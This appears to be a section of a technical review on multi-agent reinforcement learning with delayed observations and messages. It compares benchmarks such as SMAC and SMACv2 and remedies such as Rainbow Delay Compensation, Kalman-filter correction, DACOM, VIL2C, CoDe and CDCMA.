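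Mednikov and Gal (2026), in *Decoupled Delay Compensation*, took policies trained without delay and tested them on six tasks. Two are tag and spread, and in another two, agents must move a shared object together. In the last two, several agents control the joints of one robot, which is an arm in Reacher and a two-legged robot in Walker2d. Each agent sees its own part of the system immediately and receives information about the others late.

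Performance without compensation fell rapidly as the delay grew. On Walker2d, the team collapsed even at the shortest delay. On Reacher and one of the object tasks, the agents overshot their targets and lost coordination. For the continuous-control tasks, Mednikov and Gal tested policies trained with an actor-critic method, using eight random seeds and 50 test episodes per seed. The first kind of loss therefore does not depend on QMIX or on one unlucky training run. Since these policies never trained under delay, the tests do not measure how well actor-critic methods learn from delayed observations.

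Walker2d's sensitivity to delay also illustrates why the performance an uncompensated policy loses can differ from the information the delay removes. Mednikov and Gal trained a network to predict the next state, and some of its lowest errors were on Walker2d and Reacher. Its errors were higher on tag and spread, where it could not predict the agents' intentions. The Walker2d robot's movements are thus relatively predictable, but its balance depends on corrections that fit its present posture, so a small timing error is enough to make it fall.

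### What the benchmarks leave open

The evidence comes from a small set of tasks that researchers reuse. Gao and colleagues also tested delayed messages on particle tasks and SMAC maps. In the particle tasks, they removed teammates from the agents' view, which gives the agents more reason to communicate.

StarCraft battles are also more predictable than they look. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained policies that receive only the time step and the agent's identity. Without observations, a team cannot react to the battle and largely repeats a memorized series of actions. On several SMAC maps, such a team did as well as one with normal observations, and on others it won many battles. Observation delay cannot affect a policy that uses no observations, so a delay test on maps where such a policy does well may reveal little about how agents cope with old information.

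The policies without observations failed completely on only four maps. Fu and colleagues used two of these, 5m_vs_6m and 6h_vs_8z, which are among the most suitable maps for their purpose. Their third map, 3s_vs_5z, is not among the four, which may partly explain why teams trained under delay did so well there, even with observations eight steps old.

Even the suitable maps have limited randomness. Ellis and colleagues measured how accurately a network could predict QMIX's team value with all features of the state and observations hidden. On 5m_vs_6m, hiding them increased the error by 7% of the average value, the largest increase on any SMAC map. If a battle usually unfolds the same way, an agent can learn what normally happens during the delay. The unavoidable part of the loss may therefore be smaller in SMAC than in a less predictable environment.

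In SMAC, the list of an agent's permitted actions may also reveal recent information, because it includes attacking an enemy only if that enemy is within shooting range at that moment. Fu and colleagues describe delaying the observations but don't mention delaying this list. If the list is up to date, it prevents agents from attacking enemies that have moved out of range or died, however old the agents' observations are. Ellis and colleagues found that hiding some enemies from individual agents made little difference to the results until they also removed the list.

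Their own benchmark, SMACv2, chooses the unit types and starting positions at random for every battle, and policies without observations failed on all its maps. It would be a better test of delay, but Fu and colleagues, Gao and colleagues, and Mednikov and Gal all used other benchmarks. A delay test would have to use maps on which undelayed teams win reasonably often, such as those with equal forces. On maps where the enemy has extra units, the best methods win so rarely without delay that adding it could barely lower their win rates. *Multi-Agent Decision-Focused Learning via Value-Aware Sequential Communication* (2026) repeats the criticism of SMAC but still bases its main results on SMAC. On one SMACv2 map, its method won only 0.3% of battles after a short training run of 287,000 steps.

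Another possibility is MessySMAC, which *Attention-Based Recurrence for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Stochastic Partial Observability* (2023) uses to add random observations and starting conditions to the original maps. Researchers could vary delay and randomness separately on 5m_vs_6m and compare the results with existing ones.

The delays are also simple. A uniform distribution does not capture a real network, which may be fast most of the time and then very slow for several seconds. Fu and colleagues did not choose any of the delays to harm the team most, so their results are averages and do not show how much harm an attacker who controls the delays could do.

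Such an attacker would not always choose the longest delay. In the switching-target game, two agents that follow their newest sightings earn less when one has a delay of two steps and the other a delay of three than when both have a delay of three. A test that gives every agent the longest possible delay could therefore miss the worst case.

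## What remedies recover, and how they work

A remedy for delay can add to what an agent receives, change how the team trains, correct observations before they reach a trained policy, or improve the messages that agents send one another. Remedies can only help agents make better use of old observations or get newer information to them sooner, and they cannot replace information that has not arrived.

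### Adding an agent's own actions to its input

Chen and colleagues applied the augmented state to MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient), an actor-critic method. MADDPG gives every agent its own policy and trains each policy with a central critic that receives all agents' observations and actions. In the delay-aware version, each policy also receives its agent's pending actions, and the critics also receive the whole team's pending actions.

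In the predator-prey test, three predators and a prey all acted one, two or three steps late. The table shows how many times per episode the predators touched a prey trained without pending actions or a central critic.

| Predators' training | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither addition | 9.1 | 8.8 | 8.3 |
| central critic | 14.9 | 14.5 | 13.5 |
| pending actions | 11.4 | 13.1 | 16.8 |
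| both | 17.0 | 17.6 | 19.2 |

The central critic alone helps more than the pending actions alone at a delay of one step, but less at three steps, because each agent then has more pending actions to account for. Predators that receive pending actions as input do better as the delay grows, probably because the prey also acts late and doesn't receive this input.

Chen and colleagues also simulated four cars that all turn left at a crossing without traffic lights. A car travelling at 10 metres per second moves 8 metres during a 0.8-second delay. At that delay, ordinary MADDPG succeeded in fewer than 40% of trials, while the delay-aware cars learned to cross without crashing.

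The larger input can also make learning harder. In one task, ordinary MADDPG did slightly better than this method when the delay was below 0.2 seconds. The method also assumes a fixed delay, and after training, an agent still doesn't know what its teammates have just done.

### Rebuilding the present observation

Rainbow Delay Compensation (RDC), a training method from Fu and colleagues, deals with random delays that differ between entities. Each agent has a compensator that estimates the present observation, and the agent's policy acts on that estimate. The compensator and the policy train at the same time because, as the policies improve, they change the situations the compensator has to predict.

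The compensator receives the latest delayed observation, the agent's recent actions, information about which entries are late and, optionally, older observations. It outputs a correction to add to the delayed observation. Fu and colleagues built two versions:

- *Flash* produces the whole correction at once. It receives the length of each entity's delay.
- *Echo* works in rounds, each of which advances the late entries by one time step. It receives only a marker for whether each entry is late, and a mask protects entries that are already up to date.

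At step 4 of the earlier example with two predators, predator 1 sees its teammate at position 12, two steps late, and the prey at position 8, one step late. The true positions are 10 and 7. Flash should output −2 for the teammate and −1 for the prey. Echo should correct the teammate's position first to 11 and then to 10, and the prey's position once, to 7.

Let $z$ be the delayed observation, $z^*$ the undelayed one and $u$ the compensator's output. Let $\ell(u,v)$ measure how far an output $u$ is from a target $v$, using cross-entropy for discrete entries such as a unit's status and squared error for continuous ones such as positions. The training losses are then

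$$\mathcal{L}_{Flash} = \ell\big(u,\; z^*-z\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{Echo} = \frac{1}{d_{\max}}\sum_{k=1}^{d_{\max}} \ell\big(u^{(k)},\; g^{(k)}-z^{(k-1)}\big),$$

where $z^{(k-1)}$ is Echo's own estimate after $k-1$ rounds and $g^{(k)}$ is the correct observation after $k$ rounds. Since each target starts from Echo's own estimate, later rounds learn to repair earlier errors. If the first round moves the teammate to 11.2 instead of 11, the target for the second round is −1.2 instead of −1.

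Echo is slower than Flash because it needs several rounds. On tag with a delay of six steps, Echo took about 0.02 seconds to produce an estimate, and Flash took 0.004 seconds. For a robot that acts fifty times a second, 0.02 seconds is a whole time step, so Echo's computation would add to the delay.

Flash depends more on older observations than Echo does. With a three-step delay on the reference task, Flash scored −34.2 without them and −17.4 with them. A team with a true-state critic and no compensator scored −26.1, so a compensator with too little input can be worse than none. Echo scored −18.0 without older observations. On two of the StarCraft maps, adding older observations to Echo lowered its win rate at most delays.

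### Learning from a teacher with short delays

Fu and colleagues also use *distillation*, in which one network learns to imitate another. They first train a teacher for 10 million steps with delays of one to three steps. A student then trains under the full range of delays, up to six steps in StarCraft, and minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{TD} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{teacher}.$$

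The first part of the loss is the usual squared TD error. The second penalizes differences from the teacher's actions and Q-values, and keeps the student's mixer close to the teacher's. In StarCraft, the teacher's influence stays at full strength for 2 million steps, then fades to zero by 4 million. The teacher gives the student useful tactics early in training, when teams trained under delay often fail to learn any.

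Fu and colleagues found that a teacher trained without delay did not work, although such a teacher plays best. They gave the teacher undelayed observations and the student compensated ones, and they suspect that because of this mismatch, the teacher's better decisions interfered with the student's learning.

The earlier example of an agent with a safe action shows how this can happen. With a three-step delay, the safe action yields a reward of 0.78 and following the last sighting yields 0.756 on average, so the agent should take the safe action. A teacher that sees the target always picks the correct side and never takes the safe action, so a student that imitates it never learns to take it either. The student learns to follow the last sighting, which matches the teacher's choice 75.6% of the time.

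The teacher with short delays receives the same compensated observations as the student, so its advice depends only on information the student also has. That advice can still be too risky, because following the sighting yields 0.9 at a delay of one step, and a teacher trained on such delays has less incentive to play safe. The student can correct this once the teacher's influence has faded. Fu and colleagues changed both the teacher's training and its input, so it is unclear which change caused the difference in results.

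### How much Rainbow Delay Compensation recovers

The table shows the share of StarCraft battles won at each fixed delay. Both versions use older observations, the true-state critic and the teacher, which replaces early undelayed input.

| Map | Compensator | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps | 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3s_vs_5z | Flash | 99.8% | 99.3% | 99.4% | 94.9% | 82.9% |
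| 3s_vs_5z | Echo | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 97.1% | 80.0% |
| 5m_vs_6m | Flash | 85.5% | 84.6% | 82.5% | 62.3% | 40.1% |
| 5m_vs_6m | Echo | 86.3% | 85.2% | 79.9% | 65.2% | 51.8% |
| 6h_vs_8z | Flash | 90.6% | 81.6% | 43.1% | 12.6% | 3.4% |
| 6h_vs_8z | Echo | 94.1% | 89.3% | 57.6% | 19.5% | 6.2% |

When tested without delay, the full version of Echo wins slightly more often than the team trained without delay, which won 84.8% on 5m_vs_6m and 92.0% on 6h_vs_8z. However, the teacher and the student together trained for up to 16 million steps, and the team trained without delay for only 6 million, so the result does not show that training under delay produces better players. Fu and colleagues also attribute such small gains to the extra training, since on two of the particle tasks the team trained without delay was still improving when its training ended.

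Adding Echo to a team that already has the true-state critic and early undelayed input, but no teacher or older observations, shows what the compensator itself contributes. On 5m_vs_6m, the win rate hardly changes at a delay of two steps, from 80.2% to 78.4%, but rises from 3.0% to 44.7% at eight steps. It also rises from 58.1% to 81.9% with no delay, probably because Echo has this information and can leave the observation as it is, whereas a team without a compensator may correct for a delay that isn't there. Most of the recovery at two steps therefore comes from better training, and the compensator is needed mainly when delays are long or vary.

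Accurate reconstruction does not fully explain why these remedies work. On 5m_vs_6m, Echo's estimates had much larger errors than Flash's, but the full version of Echo won about as often at short delays and more often at a delay of eight steps. The teacher also improved the teams' performance without making the compensators much more accurate. These comparisons, like the others by Fu and colleagues, may rest on single training runs, so small differences are weak evidence.

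The full version does not always perform best. On 3s_vs_5z at eight steps, it won 80.0% of battles with Echo, while a team that had only early undelayed input won 88.4%.

In the particle environments, the remaining loss depends on how predictable the hidden events are. When the delay increased from zero to twelve steps, the score for the full version of Echo fell from −31.8 to −33.2 on spread, where the landmarks never move, and from 209.8 to 160.5 on tag, where the prey can change direction at any time.

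### Estimating the present for a finished policy

Mednikov and Gal leave training unchanged. The agents learn without delay, which avoids the learning problems that delay causes, and a filter corrects delayed observations before they reach the policies. This suits a team that is too expensive to retrain or whose policies cannot be changed.

The filter combines a learned model of how a teammate's state changes with a *Kalman filter*, a standard method that weighs a prediction against a measurement according to how uncertain each is. The learned model is a GRU trained on recordings of the team acting without delay. For a single number such as a position, let $\hat x$ be the estimate and $v$ its uncertainty. When a message arrives, the filter goes through three stages.

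1. **Predict.** The filter starts from its saved estimate for the step before the message was sent. The network $f$ predicts the change over one step, and the uncertainty grows by $v_{model}$, the typical squared error of the network:

$$\hat x^- = \hat x + f(\hat x), \qquad v^- = v + v_{model}.$$

2. **Update.** The filter moves the prediction towards the received value $z$. The share $K$ is larger when the prediction is uncertain and smaller when the sensor is noisy:

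$$K = \frac{v^-}{v^- + v_{sensor}}, \qquad \hat x = \hat x^- + K(z-\hat x^-), \qquad v = (1-K)\,v^-.$$

3. **Roll forward.** The filter saves the result and applies the network once for each step of delay. The policy receives the final estimate.

Suppose a message arriving at step 10 gives a teammate's position at step 7 as 13.4. The saved estimate for step 6 is 12, and the network predicts 13 for step 7. If $v$ is 2 and both $v_{model}$ and $v_{sensor}$ are 1, then $K$ is 0.75 and the new estimate for step 7 is 13.3. If the network predicts that the teammate will keep moving one unit per step, the policy receives 16.3 as the estimate for step 10.

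When the next message arrives, the filter starts from 13.3 instead of 16.3, so errors from rolling forward do not accumulate. If several messages arrive at once, it processes them in order, and if none arrives, it rolls the last saved estimate forward one more step.

The filter helped most on Walker2d, where it let the two-legged robot keep walking over a much wider range of delays. A Kalman filter that used a simple motion formula instead of the network failed on Walker2d and on the robot arm, but did as well as the learned model on one of the tasks with a shared object. The update stage mattered only when observations were noisy. Without noise, rolling the network forward from the last message worked just as well, as expected, because $K$ is then close to 1.

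Mednikov and Gal compared the methods on two particle tasks, tag and spread. The filter performed about as well as RDC, with slightly lower returns on tag. It took about 0.007 seconds for a six-step delay on similar hardware, closer to Flash's time than to Echo's. They did not compare the methods in StarCraft, where RDC has the most difficulty.

The prediction error was higher on tag and spread because the network could not predict other agents' intentions. The error stayed at about 0.20 on a normalized scale no matter how long the network trained. Discrete actions and long time steps add to the error because the state can change a lot between two observations.

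An uncertain prediction can also be misleading even if it has the smallest possible average error. Suppose a network has to predict the switching target, with left coded as −1 and right as +1. If the target was on the left three steps ago, the output with the smallest squared error is

$$0.756 \times (-1) + 0.244 \times (+1) = -0.512,$$

although the target is never at −0.512. A policy that trains with a compensator can learn that this value means "probably left". A policy that trained without delay has never received such a value and has not learned when to be cautious. Mednikov and Gal suggest that future policies could receive the filter's uncertainty as an additional input and train together with the filter.

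### Deciding how long to wait for a message

When agents share observations through messages, an agent can wait for the latest messages before it acts. *DACOM* (Yuan, Chung et al., 2022) lets each agent learn how long to wait. A network called TimeNet chooses a waiting time from the agent's observation and recent network conditions. The agent then acts on the messages that arrive in time and on older ones it has stored. The critic evaluates the waiting time together with the action, so the agent can learn to wait when the benefit of a message outweighs the harm of acting late.

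Yuan and colleagues tested delays of 10% to 90% of a time step. On slow networks, teams that ignored these delays did worse on time-sensitive tasks than teams that did not communicate. DACOM cannot do much about messages that take several steps, because agents that waited for them would miss several decisions.

VIL2C, the method of Zhang and colleagues, also influences which messages arrive first. It defines the value of a message from agent $i$ to agent $j$ as

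$$\text{VoI}_{ij} = \frac{D_{KL}\big(P(a_j \mid o_j, m_i)\,\|\,P(a_j \mid o_j)\big)}{\tau_{ij}},$$

which is the change that the message makes to the receiver's action probabilities, divided by its transmission time. The sender gives more bandwidth and power to messages with a higher value. It can't know a message's effect in advance, so a network trained with central information learns to choose the allocation from what the sender itself observes.

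The receiver recalculates its action probabilities after each message and acts once their entropy, a measure of uncertainty, falls below a threshold. With two possible actions and a threshold of 0.5 bits, an agent that considers both equally good has an entropy of 1 bit and keeps waiting. At probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.47 bits and the agent acts. (Zhang and colleagues write that a higher threshold leads to longer waiting, but their rule implies the opposite.)

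In the SMACv2 tests of VIL2C, an agent repeats its previous action while it waits. On a map with Terran units, VIL2C won 55% of battles, compared with 35% without the stopping rule and 28% without the learned allocation. On a map with Zerg units, it won 48%, compared with 28% without the stopping rule and 41% without the learned allocation.

Both rules can go wrong when information is misleading. The formula measures how much a message changes the receiver's action, whether or not the change is an improvement. An old message can also make an agent confident in the wrong action and cause it to stop waiting too early.

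### Messages that are still useful when they arrive

When a message takes several steps to arrive, the sender can describe what it will do rather than what it sees. *CoDe* (Song, Lin and colleagues, 2025) adds an "intent" to each message, a vector from which a network can predict the sender's next actions. An additional training loss keeps successive intents similar, so an intent that arrives late is still roughly right.

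In CoDe, the receiver weights each message by how relevant its intent is, then multiplies that weight by a discount factor for each step of the message's age. With a factor of 0.9, a five-step-old message keeps 59% of its weight. The weights are not rescaled afterwards, so if all messages are old, the agent relies more on its own observations. Song and colleagues report that CoDe outperformed the methods they compared it with under both fixed and varying delays. However, they trained it without delay, so its agents could not learn which old messages are still reliable.

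An agent can announce its future actions to give teammates information they could not predict from delayed observations. In the shared-bit example, an agent with a three-step delay cannot know what a teammate did in the last three steps if the teammate acts on private signals. If the teammate announced its flips three steps ahead and kept to them, the agent would know the bit exactly, but the teammate could not change those flips in response to signals that arrived in the meantime.

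In CDCMA, Gao and colleagues' method, the sender predicts what it will observe. It estimates its teammates' next actions, uses them to predict its own next observation, and repeats this up to a chosen number of steps, the *prediction horizon*. Its message combines these predictions with its history. The sender is well placed to make the predictions because it knows its own recent observations, which the receiver does not.

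An agent also has to decide whom to ask for a message. For each teammate, it estimates a score

$$c_{ij} = \text{gain}_{ij} - \lambda\,\text{cost}_{ij}.$$

The gain is how much a critic's value estimate rises when the agent has the delayed message rather than none. The cost is how much the delay changes the action probabilities derived from that critic. The agent requests a message only if its score is positive, and gives higher-scoring messages more weight when they arrive. The team did worse with $\lambda=0$, which left only the gain in the score.

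Gao and colleagues tested CDCMA on 1o_10b_vs_1r, a StarCraft map on which ten Banelings must find and attack one Roach and depend on a scout, the Overseer, to locate it. At the hardest setting, where most messages took three to five steps to arrive, CDCMA won 73.4% of battles and TGCNet, the next best method, won 44.5%. The standard deviations across four training runs were 5.4 and 10.3 percentage points, respectively, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

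The same experiment is a less fair test of the other methods designed for delay. CoDe won 25.0% and DACOM 22.7%, but Gao and colleagues had to reimplement CoDe and ran DACOM without TimeNet, the part that adapts to delay. TGCNet was designed for messages that arrive immediately.

On a third map, MMM2, CDCMA's win rate fell from 89.1% without delay to 82.0% at the hardest setting, while TGCNet's fell from 84.4% to 58.6%.

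Predicting observations contributed more than any other part of CDCMA in a test on cooperative navigation, a task similar to spread. On a predator-prey task with a maximum delay of five steps, Gao and colleagues compared prediction horizons of zero, three, five and ten steps. Performance improved as the horizon increased to five steps but was worse at ten. A horizon shorter than the maximum delay does not reach the moment when the slowest messages arrive, and a longer one adds less accurate predictions that no receiver needs.

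Part of the error at long horizons comes from how the task orders its observations. Each predator sees the three nearest prey, listed by distance. When two prey swap places in this list, the predictions for those two entries refer to the wrong prey, even if the predicted movements were reasonable.

### What each remedy needs to know

| Remedy | Information about delay while acting | Requirements for training |
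|---|---|---|
| Delay-aware MADDPG | The agent's own fixed delay | Training under that delay |
| RDC | The age of each part of the observation | Undelayed observations and a teacher |
| Execution-time filter | Time stamps, with each sender's messages in order | Undelayed recordings of the team |
| DACOM | Recent network delays or transmission rates | Simulated network conditions |
| VIL2C | The state of the communication channel | The effect of each message on its receiver |
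| CoDe | The time at which each message was sent | Messages without delay |
| CDCMA | Only the maximum delay, to set the horizon | Up-to-date messages for comparison |

Echo's network receives only a marker for each late entry, but the method still needs each entry's exact age so that the mask stops correcting it at the right time. CDCMA needs the least information while acting. Its agents have no access to a message's age, so they cannot identify which of the predicted observations corresponds to the present.

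A simulator provides undelayed observations. On real machines, time-stamped observations can serve as training targets once they arrive. The true-state critic is harder to use outside a simulator because some parts of the state may never appear in any observation.

Wrong information about delays can cancel a remedy's benefit. If a teammate moves one position per step and the filter treats a three-step-old message as one step old, its estimate is two positions behind. Clocks on different machines therefore must agree to within a fraction of a time step.

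### Long delays in tightly coupled tasks

Every remedy loses effectiveness as delays grow, and the loss is greatest where several agents must act precisely together. The full version of RDC, using Echo, won 89.3% of battles on 6h_vs_8z under random delays of up to six steps, but only 45.2% under random delays of three to nine steps. At a fixed delay of eight steps, it won 6.2%. Little comparable evidence exists for the other methods. Chen and colleagues tested delays of up to ten steps only on particle tasks, where performance also declined, and Gao and colleagues tested delays of at most five steps.

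One reason is that small prediction errors add up over time and across entities. An agent on 6h_vs_8z observes five teammates and eight enemies. Suppose a compensator predicts each entity's next step correctly 99% of the time, and that errors are independent and never cancel. The chance that the whole observation is correct is then 88% after one step, 59% after four and 35% after eight.

Agents with separate compensators can also form different estimates of the present. The team can then earn less when each agent acts on its own best estimate, as in the target game with unequal delays. Improving each agent's estimate does not solve this problem. The agents would have to learn when to ignore newer information, and training without delay gives them no incentive to do so.

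Fu and colleagues don't believe long delays make the battles unwinnable. They point out that their compensator uses only one agent's view and does not account for how the other agents affect the environment. Their teams also had almost no practice with delays of six steps or more. Training the same teams with delays of six to ten steps would help show how much of the failure comes from unfamiliar delays.
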